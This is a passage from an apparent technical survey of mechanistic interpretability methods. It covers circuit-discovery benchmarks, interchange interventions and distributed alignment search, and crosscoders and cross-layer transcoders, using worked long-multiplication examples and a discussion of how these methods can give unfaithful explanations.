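ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but zeros were the worse choice in GPT-2. This is probably because zero means "absent" in a compiled network, while in GPT-2 it can be a value that no prompt produces. A perfect score on Tracr networks therefore does not show which settings to use on a language model. In the compiled networks, patching also missed the components that depend only on position, because position information is the same in a clean and a corrupted prompt. It found them once the researchers randomised that information too.

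As another control, the same paper tested the methods on trained networks whose weights had been shuffled. Shuffling destroyed the networks' ability to do the task, so there was no circuit to find. All the methods did worse on the shuffled networks, as they should. But two alternatives to ACDC could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the trained network, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros. Such methods may also add spurious parts to a real circuit.

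*InterpBench* (2024) provides partly synthetic transformers that are intermediate between compiled and ordinary networks. It uses gradient descent to train each one to follow a chosen circuit and to keep all other parts from affecting the output. The weights therefore look more like those of a normal model, but the correct circuit is still known. However, the training prevents much of what makes real models difficult to analyze, such as redundant routes outside the intended circuit.

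The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) also compares circuit-discovery methods on ordinary language models. The best performers in its circuit track were methods based on attribution and methods that train a mask, a set of numbers that determine how much of each connection to keep. The benchmark has no known correct circuits for ordinary models, so it measures how much of a model's behaviour circuits of different sizes preserve. Its arithmetic tasks are addition and subtraction, with each operand and answer written as a single token. They do not test whether a method can find a circuit for multiplication, or one that stores partial products at earlier digits.

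## Testing a hypothesised algorithm against several layers at once

In a circuit search, researchers first find the important parts of the network and then work out what they compute. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for where the network stores each of its intermediate results. This approach is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully summarises a complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that the theory also covers activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and circuit analysis.

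### Swapping a running value

A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a graph, with one node for each variable and arrows from the variables that determine it.
2. Assign each variable to a site in the network, such as some directions in the residual stream at one layer and token. This assignment is the alignment.
3. Run the network on a base problem, but give one site the value it has on a donor problem. Make the same swap in the algorithm. This is an interchange intervention.
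4. Check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The swaps in the network use activation patching, but the algorithm predicts a particular new answer, whereas ordinary patching only measures whether the answer changes.

In long multiplication, each running value determines one digit of the answer and the carry to the next position. The running value for the tens is 10 in 12 × 34 and 4 in 11 × 22. If we replace the 10 with the 4 in 12 × 34, the tens digit changes from 0 to 4, the carry drops from 1 to 0, and the hundreds digit drops from 4 to 3. The algorithm therefore predicts 348 instead of 408. Making the same replacement at a site that holds something else would give a different answer.

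| What the site supplies to later parts | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The running value | 348 |
| Only the tens digit | 448 |
| Only the carry | 308 |
| The whole problem | 242 |
| Nothing | 408 |

The donor has to be chosen so that the first two rows give different answers. A swap from 12 × 54 would give 448 for both, because its second running value is 14, which has the same carry as 10. *MIB* (2025), the benchmark paper from the previous section, uses a similar test for addition. Moving the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, whereas moving the tens digit would give 72.

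The alignment also has to fit the network's wiring. Bai and colleagues could read the running value after the second layer's attention in their two-layer multiplier. But the second layer's attention reads only the first layer's output, so information at that site can reach the next answer position only through the printed digit. A swap there could therefore change the tens digit to 4 without removing the carry. If the network computes each running value by subtracting the printed digits from the total of the partial products, it would get (408 − 48)/100 = 3.6 for the hundreds, which is not a possible running value. Failing to produce 348 would then be evidence against this alignment, but the site could still determine the tens digit.

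### When the value sits in two places

Suppose two sites, perhaps in different layers or at different tokens, together hold the running value. The table shows what happens in three invented networks when we swap the first site, the second, or both.

| How the sites share the value | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy sets the tens digit, the other the carry | 448 | 308 | 348 |
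| One holds 2 × 3 = 6, the other 1 × 4 = 4, and a later part adds them | 368 | 388 | 348 |
| Both hold 10, and a later part uses the larger | 408 | 408 | 348 |

All three networks use the running value exactly as the algorithm says, and all three fail every test of a single site.

If two layers add their parts to the stream at the same token, the stream after the later layer contains the sum, so researchers can test both layers with one swap there. If something between the two layers has already used the first part, or the sites are at different tokens, they have to swap both parts in the same run. Baeumel and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the neurons for one digit position in layers 15 to 24 together. They also checked that the swap raised the probability of the intended mixed answer but not of answers with other digits replaced.

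### Learning which directions to swap

Even at a single site, a variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the donor. If h₁ stored the first input, copying it across should make the answer true. In fact the sum rises only to 1.54 and the answer stays false. But the neurons are just the inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the sum becomes 1.88 and the answer is true.

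Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If h is the base activation and h_donor the donor activation at the same site, the network continues with

h′ = h + RᵀMR(h_donor − h)

where R is the rotation and M keeps k of the rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, with the network's own weights frozen.

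Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal, so A A B B and A B C D are true and A B C C is false. In the first layer of a 16-neuron-wide network, DAS found separate subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", with an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, and guessing gives about 0.50. At the second and third layers, DAS reached only 0.57 and 0.50. These scores come from the swaps used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

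Their second experiment used a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace that appeared to encode whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car", again with an IIA of 1.00. But a further rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The site held the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. Similarly, a site that stores the digits needed for the tens column would pass the 348 test even if the network had not yet multiplied them. A researcher therefore has to try splitting the subspace into its inputs before concluding that it holds the result. In the equality network, the same kind of split failed, which is good evidence that the network had computed the relation.

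### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

DAS requires the researcher to choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation, and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The task was to determine whether a price, such as $3.50, lay between two given bounds, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

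They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Both bounds, as one interval | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The first two algorithms fit much better than the others, and they are compatible because the second includes the first. Wu and colleagues located the two checks most clearly at layer 10, at a token shortly after the price. In later layers, the checks were at the last token, and swaps at the tokens in between had little effect. The same variable was therefore at different token positions in different layers.

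The alignment also transferred to new prompts. A rotation learned for the bounds $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 on $2.51 and $5.51, about the same as on the original bounds. Another rotation scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". As a control, Wu and colleagues ran the method on a model with random weights. The best alignment scored 0.69, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.66, and the alignment scored 0 on all the transfer tests.

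### From one site to several

The word "distributed" in the name of these methods means spread over neurons at one site, usually one layer and one token, rather than over several layers. Wu and colleagues tested seven layers and many tokens, but only one combination of layer and token at a time, partly because rotation matrices for several sites are so large. The matrix for one Alpaca site has 4,096² entries, or 16.8 million, and a joint rotation over two sites would have four times as many.

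Some later methods cover several sites. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied DAS to five token positions jointly while GPT-2 Small added three numbers. DAS could locate the separate inputs up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, the model partially represented several quantities at once, so no single algorithm fitted well. The paper proposes combining algorithms, with the one that applies depending on the input. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token positions in Llama 3 8B that hold a given concept.

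*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) learns which sets of neurons to change across attention heads and layers. Sets of 64 neurons spread over many layers in all three models it maps, and even very small sets involve several heads. We would expect this if the computations are distributed, but an optimiser may also use many places where one would have been enough.

Results for multiplication are mixed. Juan and colleagues used DAS to look for running values in products of a two-digit and a one-digit number. Swapping the second running value in late layers controlled that value almost perfectly but controlled the whole answer much less well. At layer 43, its subspace also overlapped strongly with that of the final product. The overlap is unsurprising, because the second running value in these problems is the product without its last digit (28 for 47 × 6 = 282). The subspace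 for the first running value at layer 36 matched later ones less and less with depth, so a researcher who applied one fixed set of directions to every layer would lose track of the value.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the incoming carry in two versions of a model that writes out its calculations, screening four layers at two points in the text. The search clearly failed, as the selected swaps produced the predicted answer on only 1 of 64 held-out pairs for one version and 8 of 64 for the other. Each swap covered only one site, so the model may still represent the carry across several. A failed search also proves little because, as Wu and colleagues note, the encoding may be highly nonlinear or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm.

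### Many explanations for one network

A successful test is also ambiguous. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to enumerate the possible explanations.

Starting from circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logic gates, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two, and each could be placed in the network in more than one way with a perfect IIA, giving 159 placements in total.

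One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it outputs 0 when neither of its two inputs is true, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are. It computes OR if we count any output above 0.2 as "true" and AND if we count only outputs above 0.7, and its activations give no reason to prefer either threshold.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the counts, at least up to four gates. A multiplication algorithm should also be easier to identify than XOR, because there are many possible running values and the algorithm predicts one answer among many for each swap. However, no one has made a comparable count for a network that multiplies.

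Part of the problem is that IIA compares only the final outputs, without checking the algorithm's other variables or its graph, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

### Any algorithm, given a powerful enough map

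DAS translates activations into variables with a rotation, but causal abstraction itself allows any translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so its activations identify the input.
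- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The idea behind the proof is simple in our example, where the activations identify the base as 12 × 34 and the donor as 11 × 22. A sufficiently powerful map can use them to compute the algorithm's prediction, 348, and then choose an activation that makes the network print it. The map does the arithmetic, so the result gives no evidence about how the network does it. The theorem uses maps that translate each layer separately, and a map that could combine layers would have even more freedom.

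Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps and reached 100% IIA on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, using randomly initialised Pythia models that cannot do the task. In the equality network, the differences between layers that Geiger and colleagues had observed disappeared. If a map succeeds at every layer, its success cannot show which layer performs the computation.

### Three replies

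The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while a powerful nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have them. However, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores for locating variables. Sutter's theorem makes those gains hard to interpret, because they could come from better descriptions of the network or from more powerful maps.

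A linear map can mislead too. Suppose coordinate P of the stream holds the running value, D holds a copy that nothing reads, and E is always 0. A later part computes P + 2E. We leave P alone and replace the base's value along the direction halfway between D and E with the donor's. With 12 × 34 as the base and 11 × 22 as the donor, D drops from 10 to 7 and E from 0 to −3. The later part then computes 10 − 6 = 4, and the answer is 348. The same swap gives the predicted answer for every pair of problems, although the network never uses D or E to multiply.

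Critics of DAS have called this sort of result an interpretability illusion. According to Méloux and colleagues, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argued, among other things, that such explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the aim is control, but it does not help researchers locate a computation. *Parasite Features* (2026) found similar cases, in which a linear map combined unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable. One warning sign in the example is that E = −3 never occurs in a normal run, so researchers should compare the activations after a swap with those from real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies this kind of mismatch.

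A second reply is to test the alignment on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map worked on ordinary held-out examples, but no longer worked well when the test used different names from the training set. The new inputs therefore need to differ from the training inputs in more than the usual ways. For multiplication, one could fit the map on some digit pairs and test it on others. Passing is more informative than failing, because an alignment may fail only because the model uses another mechanism on the new inputs, as seemed to happen with some of the task variants that Rai and colleagues tested. But even passing would not rule out the false swap through D and E, which works on all inputs.

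The remaining option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough to choose between explanations, since it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one candidate. A preference for simplicity also favours a single layer even when the network's computation spans two, because an alignment with one site is simpler than an alignment with two.

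## Dictionaries of features that span layers

Dictionary learning does not require a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, whereas causal abstraction tests one. It learns a large set of features, called a dictionary, and describes the network's activations as sums of a few of them. Researchers then work out what the features mean and how they affect one another. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations of a single layer. To study a computation spread over layers, researchers can train one such dictionary per layer or a single dictionary that covers them all.

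### One feature at many layers

Separate dictionaries for each layer duplicate every feature that persists in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example, which we can adapt to 7 × 8. Suppose the features "the first digit is 7" and "the second digit is 8" are present from layer 10 to layer 14. Together, the MLPs of layers 12 and 13 combine them into a third feature, "the problem is 7 × 8", which is present from layer 12 onwards.

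| Feature | Layers | Entries in separate dictionaries | Entries in a shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit is 7 | 10–14 | 5 | 1 |
| Second digit is 8 | 10–14 | 5 | 1 |
| Problem is 7 × 8 | 12–14 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 3 |

A graph of the 13 entries also has many more arrows, most of which show only that a feature at one layer causes the same feature at the next. The few arrows that represent multiplication are hard to find among the rest, and they appear at two layers even though the network combines the digits only once.

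### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary that several layers share. If xₙ stands for the activations at layer n, the crosscoder computes one list of feature activations, f, from all the layers and reconstructs every layer from that list:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂ₙ = Dₙf + cₙ

The encoder matrices E determine what each feature responds to, and the decoder matrices D give its direction at each layer. The vectors b and cₙ are constants. Training minimises

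Σₙ |xₙ − x̂ₙ|² + Σᵢ fᵢ · (|D₁,ᵢ| + |D₂,ᵢ| + …)

where |Dₙ,ᵢ| is the length of feature i's decoder vector at layer n. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once, and it charges separately for every layer that a feature helps to reconstruct.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But each of its features has an encoder and a decoder at all 18 layers, so it takes 18 times as much compute to train. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

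This comparison understates the benefit to researchers, who have to interpret a feature only once even though the loss penalizes it at every layer. When Lindsey and colleagues counted each active feature once for the whole model, the crosscoder needed far fewer features for the same reconstruction error.

The crosscoder also showed feature drift, meaning that the same feature can point in different directions at different layers. It can represent drift because it has a separate decoder for each layer. Most directions were more stable than chance would predict, but they changed substantially even between layers where the feature was strong. An earlier method looked for features that kept the same direction throughout the network, so it would count a drifting feature as several features.

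MLPs probably cause some of this drift. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained features on the stream before an MLP to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features appeared only in the stream, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. A shared feature's direction in the stream was only weakly related to its direction in the MLP's output. The MLP seems to write many existing features back into the stream along new directions, without computing anything new.

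### Features that depend on only one or two layers

A crosscoder feature can have a long decoder vector at every layer even if its value depends on only one of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested for this by setting the crosscoder's input activations to zero one layer at a time and measuring the relative change in each feature. They divided the sum of a feature's changes over all layers by the largest change. With eight layers, this "functional coherence" is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. They calculated "norm coherence" the same way from the lengths of the decoder vectors.

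In crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Decoder lengths are therefore poor evidence that a feature combines information from many layers.

Demou and colleagues point out that nothing in the training loss rewards a feature for using several layers. They propose two changes:

- **Factorisation.** All layers' encoder and decoder weights come from a small set of shared factors, so adjusting a feature at one layer also adjusts it at others.
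- **Masking.** During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being zero, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct every layer. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is missing.

The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but factorisation alone did not increase it. The new crosscoders also reduced the squared reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. The next table gives the average F1 score, out of 100, for how well the features identified categories of text, such as news topics or programming languages.

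| Model | Separate dictionaries | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The best scores come from the version whose features still depend on about two layers, so dependence on more layers does not explain the improvement. An AI judge also found 3 to 13 times as many features with a shared meaning in the masked version as in the standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge is not always reliable, and each result comes from a single training run.

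Low functional coherence is not necessarily a fault either. If "the first digit is 7" stays in the stream for eight layers, a crosscoder can read it equally well from any one of them. In the masked version of Gemma's crosscoder, one digit detector had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a feature for US states and cities had 6.9, but the digit detector is more useful for arithmetic. Because masking forces features to read several layers, a high score reflects how the dictionary detects a feature, not how many layers the network uses to build it.

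### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads all layers cannot show the steps of a circuit, since a feature that helps to reconstruct layer 5 may get its value from layer 15. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) keeps the layers in order, because each feature reads from a single layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

zₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ z₁ + D₂→ₙ z₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ zₙ

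Here xₖ is the residual stream that layer k reads, zₖ contains the activations of the features at that layer, and ŷₙ is the predicted output of layer n's MLP. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets all others to zero.

This design suits cross-layer superposition. For the toy multiplier that splits the product between two layers, a CLT could use one feature that detects 2 × 9 and writes 30.25 at the earlier layer and −12.25 at the later one, for a total of 18.

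Researchers can replace the outputs of all the MLPs with a trained CLT's predictions. The result is called the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. Its replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and those where it was more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Per-layer transcoders, which each cover one layer, matched the original model less often.

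In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, another research company, Goodfire, reached 59% token accuracy on GPT-2 Small with about 590,000 features. Training has also become more accessible. Software released with *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 processors.

### From features to an attribution graph

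A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They add fixed error terms to make up for whatever the CLT failed to predict, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because of the error terms, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

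Freezing has a practical benefit. For one prompt, the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = zₛ · Σₙ (dₛ,ₙ · J · eₜ)

where zₛ is the activation of s, dₛ,ₙ is the vector that s writes at layer n, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. J is the linear map that carries what s wrote to the place where t reads it, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum covers the layers from that of s to the one before t.

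In an example with invented numbers, the lookup-table feature "6 + 9" from Haiku's addition circuit is at layer 8 with an activation of 2, and a feature for "the sum ends in 5" is at layer 11. If the terms in brackets for layers 8, 9 and 10 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the edge between the two features is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 1.8. If all the edges into the second feature add up to 3, the lookup feature supplies 60% of its input.

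The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting influence along paths of any length. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

The shared dictionary also shortens the graphs. For a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT merged them all into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Chains of repeated features probably occur because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models. Normalisation then scales the stream down before each read, so a feature fades unless later layers keep amplifying it.

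But the merging can also hide steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT's graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does work this way, the CLT's description is mechanistically unfaithful.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The influence between each pair of features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

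The first result is easier to obtain than it seems. With the attention patterns fixed, changing what one feature writes almost inevitably changes the features that read it directly, by roughly the amount on the edge. A harder test is whether the effect continues to a third feature and on to the output. The correlation combines direct and indirect effects, so it does not show how well the graph predicts these longer chains.

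The broader test mentioned earlier disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way, and the mismatch between them grew from layer to layer. The sizes of the effects diverged much more than their directions, perhaps because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed. Larger dictionaries did not help, and the largest did slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems.

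The case studies, including the one on 36 + 59, gave better results, but their tests were easier to pass because they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, the researchers also had to choose the layer at which to stop the intervention, and they typically chose the one that gave the largest effect. These experiments are stronger evidence for the main paths through a graph than for its individual edges.

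Goodfire's replication shows another limitation of graphs that describe a single prompt. It used the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, with a sentence about a war that began in 1711. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" raised the scores of large numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature was active only for start years from 06 to 14. In the earlier manual study of this task, single neurons compared the end year with the start year. The CLT may instead have split the comparison among many features that each cover a narrow range.

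### Connections that the network never uses

Researchers would prefer a circuit that holds for all multiplications to a separate graph for each one. The weights seem to offer this, because the direct connection between two CLT features does not depend on the prompt. This virtual weight is

V(s→t) = (Σₙ dₛ,ₙ) · eₜ

over the same layers as before. But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Many of these weights are interference, meaning that they connect features that are never active on the same input. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear link to games. Even among the very largest positive weights in their sample, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150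 million tokens.

Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[zₛzₜ] / E[zₜ]

E stands for the average over many tokens, and the name is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose the feature "the first digit is 7" has a virtual weight of 5 into a feature for board games and 0.2 into one for "the product is between 50 and 60". If the digit feature is never active together with the board-game feature, the first connection drops to zero. If the digit feature's average activation, weighted by the activation of the product feature, is 3, the second connection becomes 0.6. After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

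The correction causes problems for arithmetic. Features that rule out wrong answers do so by keeping other features inactive. TWERA removes these important connections because the connected features are never active together. It can also give a tiny weight a high score because two features often occur together. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues had more success looking only at features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems with numbers below 100. Most of the remaining virtual weights were easy to interpret without correction.

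### When a dictionary turns two steps into one

A CLT feature can write to later layers whether or not the network computes those layers' outputs directly from what the feature reads. This is the basis of the main objection to CLTs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem with a small network built by hand, which computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

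Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The network outputs 1 only if both XORs are true. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer computes e = 1 and g = 1, and the second layer computes i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The second layer takes only the first layer's results as input, so the network has a multi-step circuit.

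The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features at the first layer and none at the second. Four of these features each detected one of the input combinations that make the whole expression true. For the combination above, a single feature wrote e and g at the first layer and i at the second. The other four features corrected the output when an XOR was false. In effect, the CLT had replaced the two-step computation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data, however, found a second-layer feature that read e, f, g and h.

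If we erase e before the second layer reads it, the original network computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so i changes from 1 to 0. But in the CLT's version, i stays at 1 because no active feature reads e. This is the hand-over test from the section on sharing computations, and it shows that the two layers are not in cross-layer superposition, although the CLT suggests they are.

The same problem could affect the toy multiplier whose later layer reads the product and writes its last digit. A CLT feature for 2 × 9 could write 18 at the earlier layer and 8 at the later one. It would have the same form as the feature that wrote 30.25 and −12.25, which correctly described the parallel network. A researcher could not tell from the dictionary alone which of the two networks has an intermediate step.

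### Why extra layers cost so little

The shortcut arises because of how the CLT's loss penalises active features. The sparsity penalty is

λ · Σᵢ tanh(c · |Dᵢ| · zᵢ)

where |Dᵢ| is the length of a single long vector that joins all of feature i's decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants. Joining them makes additional layers cheap. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the joined vector has a length of only √4 = 2, while four separate features would each have a length of 1.

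In the XOR example, suppose one feature with activation 1 already writes e and g, so its decoder vector has length √2. The CLT can produce i by extending that feature to the second layer or by activating a new feature there. The table gives the extra penalty for each option, with λ left out and c set to 1.

| How the penalty measures a feature | Extend the first-layer feature | Activate a second-layer feature |
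|---|---|---|
| Length of the joined vector | 0.32 | 1 |
| Sum of the lengths at each layer | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the joined vector, inside tanh | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Sum of the lengths at each layer, inside tanh | 0.10 | 0.76 |

The paper proposes adding up the separate lengths of each layer's decoder vector. Lindsey and colleagues did this in their original crosscoder penalty, which had no tanh. They noted that the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features in the whole model. That efficiency is valuable when features persist across layers, but it also encourages the shortcut.

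The researchers had not tested this solution. A commenter who summed the lengths when training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. The last row of the table suggests a possible reason. The tanh function levels off, so once a feature is strongly active, a longer decoder vector hardly increases the penalty, however one measures its length. Without tanh, summing the lengths would penalise the two options equally, so it still would not favour the faithful one.

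Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would not prevent a shortcut between neighbouring layers, as in the XOR network.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

In the same study, the researchers looked for shortcuts in two language models. For GPT-2 Small, they trained a CLT and a matching set of per-layer transcoders. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at all layers. For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing dictionaries and several dozen prompts to compare how much the features at each layer contributed to the most likely next token. The contributions were spread fairly evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came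 from the first two layers with the CLT.

We would expect these results whether CLTs take shortcuts or work as intended. A feature that persists from layer 1 to layer 20 should appear once, at layer 1, and all its later effects should be attributed to it there. The researchers acknowledge that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut.

A case study of Gemma reciting the MIT software licence gives more specific evidence. In the licence, the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features helped produce "sell". They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and it changed verb forms similarly in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to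 these features in the CLT's graph, which connected the answer mainly to features at the first two layers.

The per-layer graph suggests that Gemma combines general knowledge of grammar with a memory of this licence, while the CLT's graph suggests that it relies on memory alone. The interventions support the first explanation, because changing the verb features also affects the output in new contexts. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

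Per-layer transcoders are themselves an imperfect standard. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely they match an MLP's response to small changes in its input. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, their cosine similarity to the MLP's response was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Researchers also cannot choose between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by comparing outputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed very similarly whichever kind replaced its MLPs.

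How much this matters for multiplication depends on the size of the lookup table that a shortcut would need. A dictionary can easily hold a feature for each of the XOR network's 16 inputs or for each product of two digits, but even the largest dictionary described here could not hold one for each of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Parts of a long multiplication still need only small tables. A dictionary can give the last digit of a product with 100 features, one for each pair of last digits, skipping any intermediate steps. The lookup-table features in Haiku's addition circuit are of this kind. The suppression experiments show that these features matter, but do not rule out that the CLT has merged several steps between the digits and the sum into one.

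### What these dictionaries leave out about attention

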